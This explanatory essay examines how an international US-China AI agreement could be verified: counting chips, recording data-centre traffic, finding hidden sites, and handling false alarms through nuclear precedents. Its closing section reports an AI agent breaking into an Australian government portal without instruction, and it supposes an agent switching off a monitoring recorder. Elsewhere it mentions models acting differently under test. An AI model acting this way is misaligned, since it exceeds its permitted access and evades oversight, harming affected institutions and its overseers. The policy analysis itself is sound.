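### Where AI falls

The severity of the trade-off between verification and secrecy depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. It considers how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, and how widely the armed forces and the economy use each technology. Inspectors need to look more closely when the uses are hard to tell apart, and a close look is more likely to reveal unrelated secrets when the technology is widely used.

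| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to recognise | Long-range missiles from the 1970s: few obstacles to agreement | Warships: agreements with no inspections or restricted ones |
| Military use hard to recognise | Production of nuclear fuel: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, space technology since 1970: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into what they call the "dead zone", where a technology's military uses are hard to tell from its civilian ones and it is widely used in both the economy and the armed forces. Military AI is hard to recognise because it can run on the same chips as civilian AI, and switching between the two may take only as long as loading another model. AI is also spreading through both the economy and the armed forces. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control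 to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that defence contractors have formed partnerships with AI companies to build military tools on the companies' most advanced models.

AI was not among the 24 technologies, however, so its place in the table is a forecast. Vaynman and Volpe call the obstacles "insurmountable", which seems too strong as a claim about every kind of AI agreement. A cap on all large training runs would not require anyone to tell military runs from civilian ones. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the interwar powers, which could have banned all motor vehicles instead of trying to identify the military ones, but would then have had to do without trucks. A cap on the largest training runs would probably be a smaller sacrifice, because it would not restrict most uses of AI.

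*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, argues that a few years of serious work could make rules for computing in data centres verifiable. It is much more pessimistic about AI inside weapons, where the forecast of a dead zone looks about right.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating what states do with such technologies instead of what they possess. The effects of an attack are easier to see than the software behind it, although they are visible only after the damage is done. This approach would not help with the Shenzhen understanding on human involvement in military decisions, because outsiders could not see a breach of it.

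### What inspectors could learn in a data centre

How much an AI inspection exposed would depend on whether inspectors only walked through the building or also examined what its chips were computing. Between them, the two kinds of inspection could expose:

- model weights, which would give a rival the finished model without the cost of training it
- algorithms and training methods, which an expert might work out from the records of a training run and carry home in memory
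- customers' data, such as medical records or company documents that the centre processes
- military workloads, whose timing alone might show that an operation was near
- targeting information, such as the position of transformers and cooling plant, which would help a saboteur or a missile planner

An inspector walking through a data centre would learn little about the model weights but a good deal about the electrical transformers. That matters more if governments expect attacks on data centres. Fujimoto and Benz describe a proposed form of deterrence in which rivals would sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance.

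The two countries would fear different losses from inspection. American companies already accuse Chinese ones of copying their models, so they would worry most about losing weights and methods. China publishes less about its armed forces and government, and Coe and Vaynman expect a more closed state to face a more severe trade-off, because inspectors there can learn more that they didn't already know.

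Managed access partly addresses a state's concern that inspection will expose its secrets. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state facing a challenge inspection can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and let inspectors choose at random which rooms to enter instead of seeing them all. If it restricts access, it must make every reasonable effort to demonstrate compliance in some other way. In Coe and Vaynman's model, such rules are meant to lower W, the advantage that the inspecting state gains, without lowering τ, the chance of detection.

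Inspection works best when inspectors can measure one thing and ignore the rest. Under the 1987 missile treaty, they had to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked very similar from outside. A neutron detector could tell them apart without disrupting operations much. Fujimoto and Benz note that AI has no comparable measurement for a dangerous model. Harack and colleagues propose to fill part of this gap with a jointly checked data centre that could test claims about computations without revealing the data behind them.

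Until something like that exists, managed access would work better for counting chips than for checking how they are used. Inspectors could leave their phones outside, follow a fixed route and count servers in rows they had picked themselves. Covers over the cabling and screens would protect trade secrets, but could also hide a violation. The chemical weapons rules also let the inspected state log off its computers, which in a data centre would remove most of what inspectors would need to see to check how the chips were used.

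Narrower inspections would make a refusal easier to interpret. A government has many innocent reasons to keep foreign engineers away from its models, but fewer to stop them counting servers in a data hall it has already declared.

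## What would inspectors of an AI agreement measure, and what could they miss?

Inspectors could count the servers in a declared data hall without learning what the chips had been computing, or whether the country had left a second hall off its list. They would therefore have to check the declared sites and also search for undeclared ones, which is probably harder.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a study from the RAND think tank, divides the problem into four questions. Three concern declared data centres: whether the chips did the work the operator describes, whether that work followed the rules, and whether the same chips also did other work. The fourth is whether the country has large numbers of undeclared chips. A government that wanted to cheat would exploit whichever question inspectors were worst at answering, so perfect records from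 every declared data centre would do little to reveal a covert project elsewhere.

The study covers only large-scale computing, which occupies thousands of advanced chips for months. Checking smaller amounts of computing would require more precise methods and might intrude on ordinary businesses and home computers.

### Counting and guarding chips

The simplest checks need no new technology. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, write that inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting the chips and setting up cameras to make sure none leave. Seals on the server cabinets would show whether anyone had opened them between visits. Inspectors could also visit during construction, as nuclear inspectors do, to check for hidden rooms.

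These methods also help inspectors search for undeclared sites, because a chip in front of a camera cannot be part of a covert project.

Inspectors might eventually be able to check a chip's location without visiting it. The chip would answer signals from servers in known places, and its reply time would show the maximum distance it could be from each server. The inspected state might need to reveal only the chip's general area. But the chip would identify itself with a secret digital key, and anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

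Inspectors could also limit what chips can do without learning what they are doing. Chips that train a model together must exchange huge amounts of data, while a model answering questions only needs to send and receive text. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest groups of, say, 128 chips with fast connections to each other and very slow ones to everything else. Such a group could serve customers efficiently but would be nearly useless in a large training run. Inspectors would need to check the cables but not see any code, so an operator worried about its secrets might accept this more easily than most other checks.

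### Six layers

Baker and colleagues group the main verification methods into six layers. They argue that any one layer, once finished, could verify compliance on its own, so several together would provide backup.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Each chip keeps a signed record of its work | Existing features are probably hackable, and rivals distrust each other's suppliers |
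| Network recorders | Separate devices record data passing between chips | The most thorough versions need redesigned networking hardware |
| Power and other sensors | Readings show whether the declared work accounts for all the activity | Small amounts of undeclared work fit within the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through protected channels | Results depend on how many people know and how loyal they are |
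| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | States use spies, hacking and intercepted communications | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

The three human layers could start soon, but according to the study, a determined state could probably get around the three technical ones until engineers develop them much further.

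Security features in chips would give the most direct view of what a chip computes. Some chips already offer confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on private data and see only the result. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted it for safety tests with the AI company Anthropic. Under an arms control agreement, these features would have to withstand government-backed attackers, and much weaker attackers have already broken similar ones. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Manufacturers often cannot repair such flaws once a chip has left the factory, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

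Separate devices avoid some of these problems because engineers can add them to existing data centres and keep them simple enough for both sides to examine. Harack and colleagues think a focused effort could produce them in as little as several months, whereas new chip features would take several years to spread. But precise measurements might require one device per chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them.

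### One check from start to finish

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes how separate devices could work together in a system for rivals who distrust each other's chips. The system is a design that Cankaya published partly so that experts could find its faults. If an agreement allowed a data centre to run only approved models, a check would go roughly as follows:

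1. The operator declares a group of servers, and inspectors confirm that every data cable leaving the group passes through a recording device. If they are right, the device records everything the servers send or receive by cable.
2. The device turns each batch of traffic into a hash, a short string of characters that works like a fingerprint. Nobody can reconstruct the traffic from the hash, but altered traffic would produce a different one. The device sends the inspecting state only the hashes, and the operator gets a copy of the same signal to confirm that nothing else is leaving. From then on, the operator cannot secretly rewrite the record.
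3. The operator stores the traffic itself and writes a log of what each stretch of it was, such as a particular model's answer to a customer. The log proves nothing yet, but it commits the operator to a claim that inspectors can test.
4. Later, the inspecting state picks some of the hashes at random. The operator could not have known which ones it would pick, so it could not have kept honest records only for those.
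5. The operator feeds the stored traffic for those hashes into a sealed set of computers inside its own data centre, which hash it again. If the hashes match, this is the traffic that the device recorded.
6. The sealed computers run the declared model again on the recorded input. If they get the recorded output, this is strong evidence that the declared model did the work.
7. Software then judges whether the work was allowed, by checking that the model is on the approved list and looking for forbidden uses in its answers.
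8. The operator, the inspecting state and a third party have each supplied some of the sealed computers. A short result leaves the room only if all of them agree.

If the operator cannot produce the traffic, or its hash does not match, the operator has failed the check. A different output in step 6 could mean that the operator lied about the work or that the equipment malfunctioned. If the sealed computers produce different results from each other, no result is released. In the last two cases, Cankaya would have the two sides investigate under a procedure agreed in advance.

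Exact re-running is difficult because AI chips' rounding varies slightly with the order in which they add numbers. The operator would therefore also have to log details such as the software version and how many requests the chips processed together. The design also suits answering questions better than training. A few hundred chips can serve a model by themselves, so a recorder around them handles only modest traffic. A training run may fill a whole data centre, and recording the data its chips exchange would take much faster equipment.

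Random sampling makes the system affordable. If a share *p* of the records breaks the rules and inspectors check *n* of them, the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If one record in 100 is bad, 300 checks have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one. If only one in 1,000 is bad, 300 checks have a 26 per cent chance, and inspectors need about 3,000 to reach 95 per cent. The number of checks needed does not grow with the size of the data centre.

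However, the amount of cheating that could escape detection grows with the total amount of work. One-thousandth of the work of 200,000 chips is the work of 200 chips, enough for a good deal of secret research. The formula also assumes that inspectors recognise every bad record they draw and that all work leaves a record.

### Undeclared work on declared chips

Work that stays inside the servers may leave no record on the cables outside. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) describe a recorder for all the traffic between a data centre and the outside world. They acknowledge that it would not directly prevent secret computing. It is meant to stop the results from leaving, since a secretly trained model is of limited use if it cannot leave the building.

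Even that protection would be incomplete, because tiny variations in a model's answers can carry hidden data. In the worst case, a data centre with 200,000 chips could leak an estimated 40 megabits a second this way, enough to move a one-terabyte model in under three days. Re-running the computations exactly would prevent most of this leakage. The recorder also relies on guards and sensors to rule out every other way of getting data out of the building.

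Power readings could help detect undeclared work. Inspectors would use the readings to estimate how much computing the chips had done, then subtract the declared work. Undeclared work might show up as unexplained power use or as declared jobs that ran more slowly than expected. The estimates would be rough, so Baker and colleagues recommend this method mainly where a small share of undeclared work would not matter much.

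Inspectors could also fill the servers' memory with random data and then ask for pieces of it back at unpredictable points. Fast, correct answers would show that the memory had no room for a hidden model. Cankaya expects this to take tens of minutes for the main memory of a group of servers and hours for their disks. The servers could not do their normal work during the test, so it would suit occasional checks better than constant monitoring.

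### What exists in late 2026

Inspectors could count chips, seal cabinets and interview staff today, but they could not carry out the full eight-step check. In July 2025, Harack and colleagues forecast that rules on computing in data centres could become verifiable, assuming five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart found that the vast majority of the methods they examined needed years of research first. They add that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. An early agreement would therefore need more intrusive inspections than a later one, at a time when the two countries had less experience of working together.

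Since then, researchers have produced detailed designs and run some small trials. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues had not built their recorder when they described it in April 2026, but they expected that a small team could build a demonstration model in only a few months. Many of the parts are ordinary, and the German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse, for example, already uses similar devices to record traffic on its trading network.

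Two trials were under way in the second half of 2026, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, was building a system to record traffic and re-run samples of work on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, was running a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes the results, including failures.

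Amodo's article gives no results from either trial, and the firm has an interest in promoting the field. Testing one rack of servers with a cooperative owner is also very different from inspecting a data centre with 100,000 chips whose owner has a government's help in deceiving inspectors. Lucid's arrangement is the more informative of the two because people outside the company control the tests.

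### Looking for undeclared chips

Inspectors can search for undeclared compute by tracking chips from the factory or by looking for suspicious buildings. Scher and Thiergart think tracking chips is more reliable, because few companies make them and because several hidden data centres could work together as one.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a narrow supply chain for AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the special memory that AI chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could register each new chip at the factory and follow it to a declared data centre. For a US-China agreement, they would also have to work inside China's own chip factories. Koopmanschap and Barten expect tracking new chips to work, but they consider only technical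 feasibility, not legal or commercial objections.

Chips already sold are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. That number is a rough, and very high, upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

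Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Epoch AI had identified the buildings that housed just 15 per cent of the world total, partly because it had looked only for the largest sites.

### Looking for buildings

Satellites find data centres mainly by their cooling equipment, which becomes less distinctive as the site gets smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten compare three sizes:

| Site, in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment visible from outside | Estimated number of data centres worldwide with at least this much power |
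|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Large water-cooled plant, unusual on such a small building | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Nothing distinctive; the site fits in a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000 |

One estimate is that states can still find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide them, but that smaller sites are much harder to detect. The figure relies on one piece of open research, a program Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones.

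Four small sites are weak evidence for a detection limit, and Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the number comes from a single analysis. It shows that sites of that size can be detected but doesn't establish the smallest detectable size. Intelligence agencies may be able to find considerably smaller sites than a program using public images can, while a government that tried to hide its data centre might conceal a larger one than the figure suggests. Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody could rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they consider the larger ones difficult to conceal.

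Thermal images and electricity records have similar limits. A site that draws 10 megawatts day and night stands out from an office building, but cryptocurrency mines, paper mills and chemical plants also draw power around the clock. A site that draws 0.1 megawatts looks like one of millions of ordinary business customers. The inspecting state would usually need the other country's electricity companies to hand over their records.

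Whether a detection threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents is good enough depends on what the agreement forbids. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals to ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ calculations. If each H100 performs about 400 trillion useful calculations a second, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s would exceed the lowest limit in about three days but would need around eight years to exceed the highest. Satellites might therefore be adequate if the limit is high but nearly useless if it is low. Better training methods would push negotiators towards lower limits over time, because developers would need less compute to reach the same dangerous abilities.

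### Why small clusters are harder to find

A state could divide 100,000 chips among 100 sites of 1,000 instead of putting them in one building. Each site would look more like its neighbours, employ fewer people and attract less attention from local officials and journalists. Inspectors would also have to rule out far more innocent buildings. If they could visit only 50 suspect sites a year, they would need 10 years to check a list of 500 candidates and 400 years to check a list of 20,000.

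Splitting up the chips used to make training much less efficient, because chips work best together when they are close to each other. Improvements in distributed training are reducing this loss. Scher and Thiergart think that groups of about 5,000 chips could be combined for a large training run, so inspectors might have to monitor sites that would be harmless on their own.

Dividing a project also creates more opportunities for discovery. People have to buy the chips, equip each building and connect the sites, and any of them might talk. Baker and colleagues point out that, unlike satellites, whistleblowers and chip tracking could expose a project however widely it was spread. Hiding from one detection method may also create evidence for another. For example, an unusual building might require a specialist contractor whose staff wonder what it is for.

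Large AI projects have involved many people. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 named 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini named 1,254, without counting everyone who built or maintained the data centres. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests encouraging such people to report violations by offering them rewards and their families asylum. An American financial regulator pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

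A secret government project would probably use fewer people, vet them carefully and watch them closely. It could also give more of the work to AI systems, leaving fewer people who could report it. Inspecting a site could establish whether it housed such a project, but inspectors would first need a reason to choose that site.

### What compute checks cannot see

A country could obey every limit on compute and still make its AI more dangerous by finding better algorithms. Scher cites research by Peter Barnett which found that about half of the technical improvements behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Some ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so developers would need more chips to confirm the most important results. That would make their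 work easier to detect, but only at a late stage.

Scher lists 28 mechanisms that might help enforce restrictions on research itself. They include automated reviews of companies' code, inspectors based permanently in AI laboratories, and advance registration of research plans. Several, such as teaching researchers the rules, are not verification in the usual sense. Some would be very intrusive, so Scher prefers automated reviews that report only possible violations.

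One of the more promising mechanisms is for inspectors to review the code for every big training run at declared sites and ask where any unfamiliar method came from. This could expose a covert project because its researchers might develop a better training method on a few hidden chips, but would probably want a large data centre to get the full benefit from it. The mechanism would not work if the country also had a large hidden data centre, and Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem.

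It is also difficult to police how a permitted model is used. Re-running a sample can show that an approved model produced a particular answer, but not whether the answer served a permitted purpose. Inspectors would have to examine the content of the requests, probably with other AI systems. AI companies already screen their own services this way, but users can disguise what they want, and it would be much harder to prove to a foreign government that the screening covered every chip.

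The two problems combine when a permitted model can do AI research. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of this research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. A covert project would then need chips and a copy of a capable model, but few or no human experts. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, so the project could also be small.

Inspectors could look for the results of forbidden research by testing each country's models regularly. If a model improved sharply while its developer's declared compute and methods stayed the same, inspectors would have reason to suspect undeclared work. But researchers cannot yet accurately predict a model's capabilities from the compute and methods used to build it, and some models behave differently when they detect a test. A surprising score would therefore justify an investigation but would not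 prove a violation.

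## How often would innocent activity look like cheating?

An anomaly, like a refusal of inspection, is weak evidence of cheating if honest states often produce one too. Chips fail, clerks mistype serial numbers and power meters drift. The share of false alarms would depend on how accurate the checks were and how common cheating was. Nobody knows either number for AI, because there has never been an agreement under which to measure them, so any calculation has to use invented figures.

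### What one alarm is worth

Suppose that 5 per cent of sites host forbidden work. This is the base rate, meaning how common cheating is before anyone considers a particular piece of evidence. Suppose also that a check catches forbidden work 90 per cent of the time and wrongly flags honest sites 10 per cent of the time. Out of 1,000 sites, 50 are cheating, and the check flags 45 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 honest sites. Only 45 of the 140 alarms are genuine, so an alarm raises the probability of cheating from 5 per cent to about 32 per cent:

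(0.90 × 0.05) / (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) ≈ 0.32

An alarm from this check would be 90 per cent likely to be right only if half of all sites were cheating. An official who already expects China to cheat, as Dodge and Hochberg do, might start from about that rate, while one who starts from a base rate of 1 per cent would put the chance of cheating at only 8 per cent after an alarm. Both could reason correctly from the same alarm and still disagree about whether it probably meant cheating.

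A 32 per cent chance of cheating is a good reason to visit the site, but a government that imposed sanctions after every such alarm would be wrong about two times in three.

False alarms also add up across sites. If each of 500 honest sites has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm in a year, and the sites are independent of each other, the chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

The inspecting state should therefore expect about five false alarms a year and would almost never have a year without one. Keeping the yearly chance of any false alarm below 5 per cent would require each site to produce no more than one in roughly 10,000 years.

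### Where to set the threshold

Inspectors can avoid false alarms by ignoring small discrepancies, but then they will miss more cheating. Suppose, again for illustration, that they use power readings to estimate undeclared computing. At honest sites, measurement errors scatter the estimates around zero in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 per cent, so about two-thirds of them fall within 1 per cent of the truth. A cheating site secretly uses 3 per cent of its computing. With one check per site per year, the choice looks like this:

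| Undeclared computing that triggers an alarm | False alarms a year at 500 honest sites | Share of cheating sites missed | Chance that an alarm is genuine, if 5% of sites cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1% | 79 | 2% | 24% |
| More than 2% | 11 | 16% | 66% |
| More than 3% | Fewer than 1 | 50% | 95% |

The best threshold depends on whether missed cheating or false alarms would do more harm. A state that feared losing its security to one covert project might accept 79 false alarms a year to catch nearly all the cheating. If every alarm set off a public quarrel, the agreement would probably not survive that many. Inspecting states will tend to want a low threshold and inspected states a high one. Mutual inspection helps a little, because each country is also inspected under the threshold it applies to the other.

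More precise instruments would make the choice easier. If the standard deviation were half a per cent instead of 1 per cent, an alarm set at 1.5 per cent would produce less than one false alarm a year at 500 sites and miss about one cheating site in 700. Nuclear inspectors have tried for decades to make their measurements more precise, with limited success.

### Missing plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert material from civilian plants to make bombs. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, compare its main method to an audit. The plant operator takes the stock at the start of a period, adds what came in and subtracts what left. The IAEA calls the result the book inventory, which is the amount that should be there. Staff then measure what is actually there, and inspectors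 check at least some of the figures for themselves. The difference is the "material unaccounted for":

material unaccounted for = opening stock + inputs − removals − measured closing stock

This figure is rarely zero, even at an honest plant. Plutonium powder sticks in cracks and corners of the equipment, and some ends up in waste that is hard to measure. The error can go either way. In 2005 the accounts of a plant at Tokai, Japan, showed 0.6 kilograms more plutonium than there should have been, according to CNIC's *Japan's Plutonium Inventory for 2005*. (CNIC, the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, is a Japanese anti-nuclear group.)

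The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb and aims to detect its sudden removal within a month. Its advisers recommend at least a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detection, with a false-alarm rate below 5 per cent. Large reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from used reactor fuel, cannot come close to meeting these targets through accounting alone. Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to process 800 tonnes of fuel a year, containing about 8,000 kilograms of plutonium, so a measurement error of 1 per cent would be 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs.

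The smallest loss that inspectors could reliably detect is larger still. For a plant of this size, Kuperman and colleagues put it at 246 kilograms, enough for more than 30 bombs, if inspectors want a 95 per cent chance of detection and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. This is about three times the measurement error because the alarm threshold has to be well above zero to avoid most false alarms, and the loss has to be well above the threshold to be detected even when errors hide part of it. On similar assumptions, a loss of 8 kilograms would set off an alarm about 6 per cent of the time, hardly more often than no loss at all.

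The IAEA responded by lowering its target to what instruments could achieve. It also uses cameras, seals and short-notice visits, but cameras and seals cannot cover every pipe and tank in a reprocessing plant. Making the same instruments' alarms more sensitive could make matters worse. Kuperman and colleagues warn that operators who face frequent false alarms may ignore them or switch the system off.

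Real losses with innocent causes can also go unnoticed. At Sellafield in England, a broken pipe leaked for eight months before accounting staff noticed an anomaly in March 2005, and it took another month to find the leak. The spilled liquid contained an estimated 190 kilograms of plutonium, enough for more than 20 bombs. Several of the detectors meant to catch such a leak had not been working.

### The glove boxes at Tokai

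Another plant at Tokai opened in 1988 to make plutonium fuel for reactors. Technicians handled plutonium powder inside 17 glove boxes, which are sealed chambers with built-in gloves. The designers expected about 1.5 kilograms to get stuck in each box, but three boxes eventually held a total of 43 kilograms, according to Nuclear Monitor's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994). By 1994 the total amount stuck was about 70 kilograms.

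The operator and the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos had developed a way to measure the stuck plutonium without opening the boxes. The method was imprecise, which contributed to an overall uncertainty of about 15 per cent, or more than 10 of the 70 kilograms. Even if all the plutonium was in the boxes, the IAEA could not rule out from these measurements alone that someone had taken enough for a bomb. It asked the operator to cut the boxes open and measure the contents directly, but the operator resisted.

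The Nuclear Control Institute, an advocacy group in Washington, made the dispute public on 9 May 1994. The next day a Japanese foreign ministry spokesman said the plutonium was "not 'missing' at all", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan Seeks To Dispel Any Notion Of Plutonium Discrepancy*. Jinzaburo Takagi, the physicist who headed CNIC, also thought diversion was unlikely, but warned that other countries might suspect it. The timing was awkward because Japan was pressing North Korea to account for its own plutonium. Yukiya Amano, a Japanese official who later ran the IAEA, rejected the comparison, saying Japan had told the inspectors everything, but officials admitted they had not volunteered the information to the public.

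The operator then shut the plant, recovered the plutonium and replaced old glove boxes, which cost $100 million. In November 1996 it announced that less than 10 kilograms remained unaccounted for. This was strong evidence for the innocent explanation, since most of the plutonium had turned up where Japan said it was. But the remainder still exceeded the 8-kilogram mark, and *Japan's Plutonium Fuel Production Facility* (1998) cites estimates that another 100 to 150 kilograms lay in scrap that was also hard to measure. The IAEA has never accused Japan of blocking inspectors in order to divert plutonium.

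Japan relied more on paperwork and laboratory estimates to explain a later discrepancy at Tokai's reprocessing plant. In January 2003 it acknowledged a gap of 206 kilograms of plutonium that had built up since 1977. A few months later the government said that 106 kilograms had gone into liquid waste, 29 had decayed radioactively and 12 were probably stuck in discarded fuel tubes, which left 59 unexplained. The IAEA endorsed these findings, according to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003). Kuperman and colleagues question how Japan could know the amounts so precisely when waste and fuel tubes are so hard to measure.

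### Innocent causes in a data centre

Chips are easier to account for than plutonium because they have serial numbers and do not turn to dust. Two careful people who count the chips in the same data hall should get the same number. Problems are more likely to come from chips that have left the hall, chips that nobody registered and estimates of what the chips computed.

Operators remove chips from data centres when they break. Suppose that a country has 100 data centres with 100,000 chips each, that 3 per cent of the chips fail every year, and that operators cannot show inspectors the remains of one failed chip in ten. After a year, each data centre would be missing only 300 chips, or 0.3 per cent of its stock, but the country would be missing 30,000, enough for three hidden sites of the size that satellites can usually find. Small gaps also build up over time. CNIC's *Japan's Separated Plutonium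 Inventory (as at 2004)* notes that a plutonium shortfall may be less than a bomb's worth in any one year but reach that amount over several years.

Private companies also resell and smuggle chips. The roughly one million advanced chips that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain untraced are already missing, though no agreement exists yet. A Chinese company that had bought restricted Nvidia chips through a middleman would have good reason to leave them off its declaration, because declaring them to American inspectors could lead to sanctions. China's declaration would then be wrong even if its government knew nothing about the chips and nobody was using them for forbidden work. An amnesty for chips declared at the start might remove some of this motive, but the United States would have to forgive breaches of its own export rules.

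Clerical errors can take years to sort out. In 2002 European inspectors found what they called an "unacceptable" amount of plutonium unaccounted for at a French fuel plant in Cadarache. Inspectors and operators had used different measurement techniques, and old records had defined materials poorly. The matter took at least two years to settle, even though the parties were not rivals. In an AI agreement, the two sides might disagree about how many H100-equivalents a newer chip is worth. For a country with a million H100-equivalents, a 5 per cent difference in the conversion would create a gap of 50,000 even if no chips were missing.

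Measurements of computing would produce anomalies too. A faulty cooling system draws extra power, and a badly calibrated meter may report power that nobody used. Rounding can also make a re-run of a model's work differ from the original even when nobody has cheated. If that happened in one of every 10,000 re-runs and inspectors carried out 1,000 a day, they would see a false mismatch about every ten days.

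Inspectors could ignore small mismatches, but that would also help cheaters, because an operator can hide data in tiny variations. A state that learned which anomalies inspectors attribute to malfunctions could make its violations look like malfunctions. Trials such as Amodo's and Lucid Computing's could help by measuring how often equipment fails a check when nobody is cheating. Without that number, neither side could tell whether ten mismatches in a month were normal.

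Secret military work would be harder to explain, even when an agreement permitted it. A government might run a permitted intelligence model in an unmarked building with its own power supply and refuse to say what the building was for. Inspectors would have accurate measurements but no explanation for them, so better sensors would not resolve the anomaly.

Some proposed warning signs would flag many ordinary businesses. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, an informal proposal whose author calls it "very raw", borrows from anti-money-laundering work and suggests looking for shell companies, orders split between several buyers, sudden increases in electricity use and new job advertisements. A company hiding its expansion from competitors might produce all of these. Such signs could help inspectors decide where to look, but they would be poor grounds for an accusation.

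### Actions that nobody ordered

AI agents, which carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, can cause anomalies that older arms control did not have to deal with. When an agent breaks into a foreign government's computers, investigators may find that nobody ordered it to, whereas a person who does so has usually acted deliberately.

This happened in Australia on 19 June 2026. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust*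 (2026) describes it as the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

The damage was small. The government said the agent had not accessed personal information, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the data "not particularly sensitive". His concern, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), was that the break-in was unintended: "It wasn't asked to." OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), saying its models had accessed government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation.

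Almost 12 weeks passed before OpenAI told the government. Its security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs, but the company did not report it until 10 September, when it emailed an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the email the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. Officials were not confident that they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them on 22 September, two days before the prime minister made the breach public. Australia's security agencies had not detected the breach.

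In its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also found that Australia's response procedures, designed for malicious attacks, did not suit an incident of this kind. The department expects more such incidents, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic have since disclosed comparable ones outside Australia.

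Australia is an American ally, and its government had little reason to suspect the US government of the breach. Suppose instead that the agent had broken into a Chinese ministry's portal and Chinese analysts had traced it to OpenAI within a week. If the Chinese government had asked for an explanation, American officials could have truthfully said they had ordered nothing. OpenAI, which had apparently not yet found the incident in its records, might have said the same. If the Americans had then admitted two months later that an American system was responsible, both honest denials would have looked like lies.

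The same could happen in the other direction. Inside an inspected data centre, an agent told to finish a training run quickly might also use chips that the operator had declared idle, or switch off a recorder that was slowing the work. If the agreement made each state responsible for everything that ran on its chips, this would be a violation rather than a false alarm, but it would still be poor evidence that the government was running a covert project.

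Such incidents could happen often even if very few tasks caused one. If one agent run in 100 million led to a break-in, there would be about ten in a billion runs. The number of runs is likely to grow as companies give agents more work, so a state that did nothing to provoke its rival could appear hostile several times a year.

But governments could not simply accept "the AI did it", because a state that had ordered an attack could say the same. The best evidence would be the agent's instructions and the record of its actions, and the company would hold both. Australian officials got their explanation from a company that wanted to repair its relationship with them. To convince China, OpenAI might have to show Chinese investigators how an unreleased model worked, and the US government would probably be reluctant to allow that.

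## How does one anomaly turn into general suspicion?

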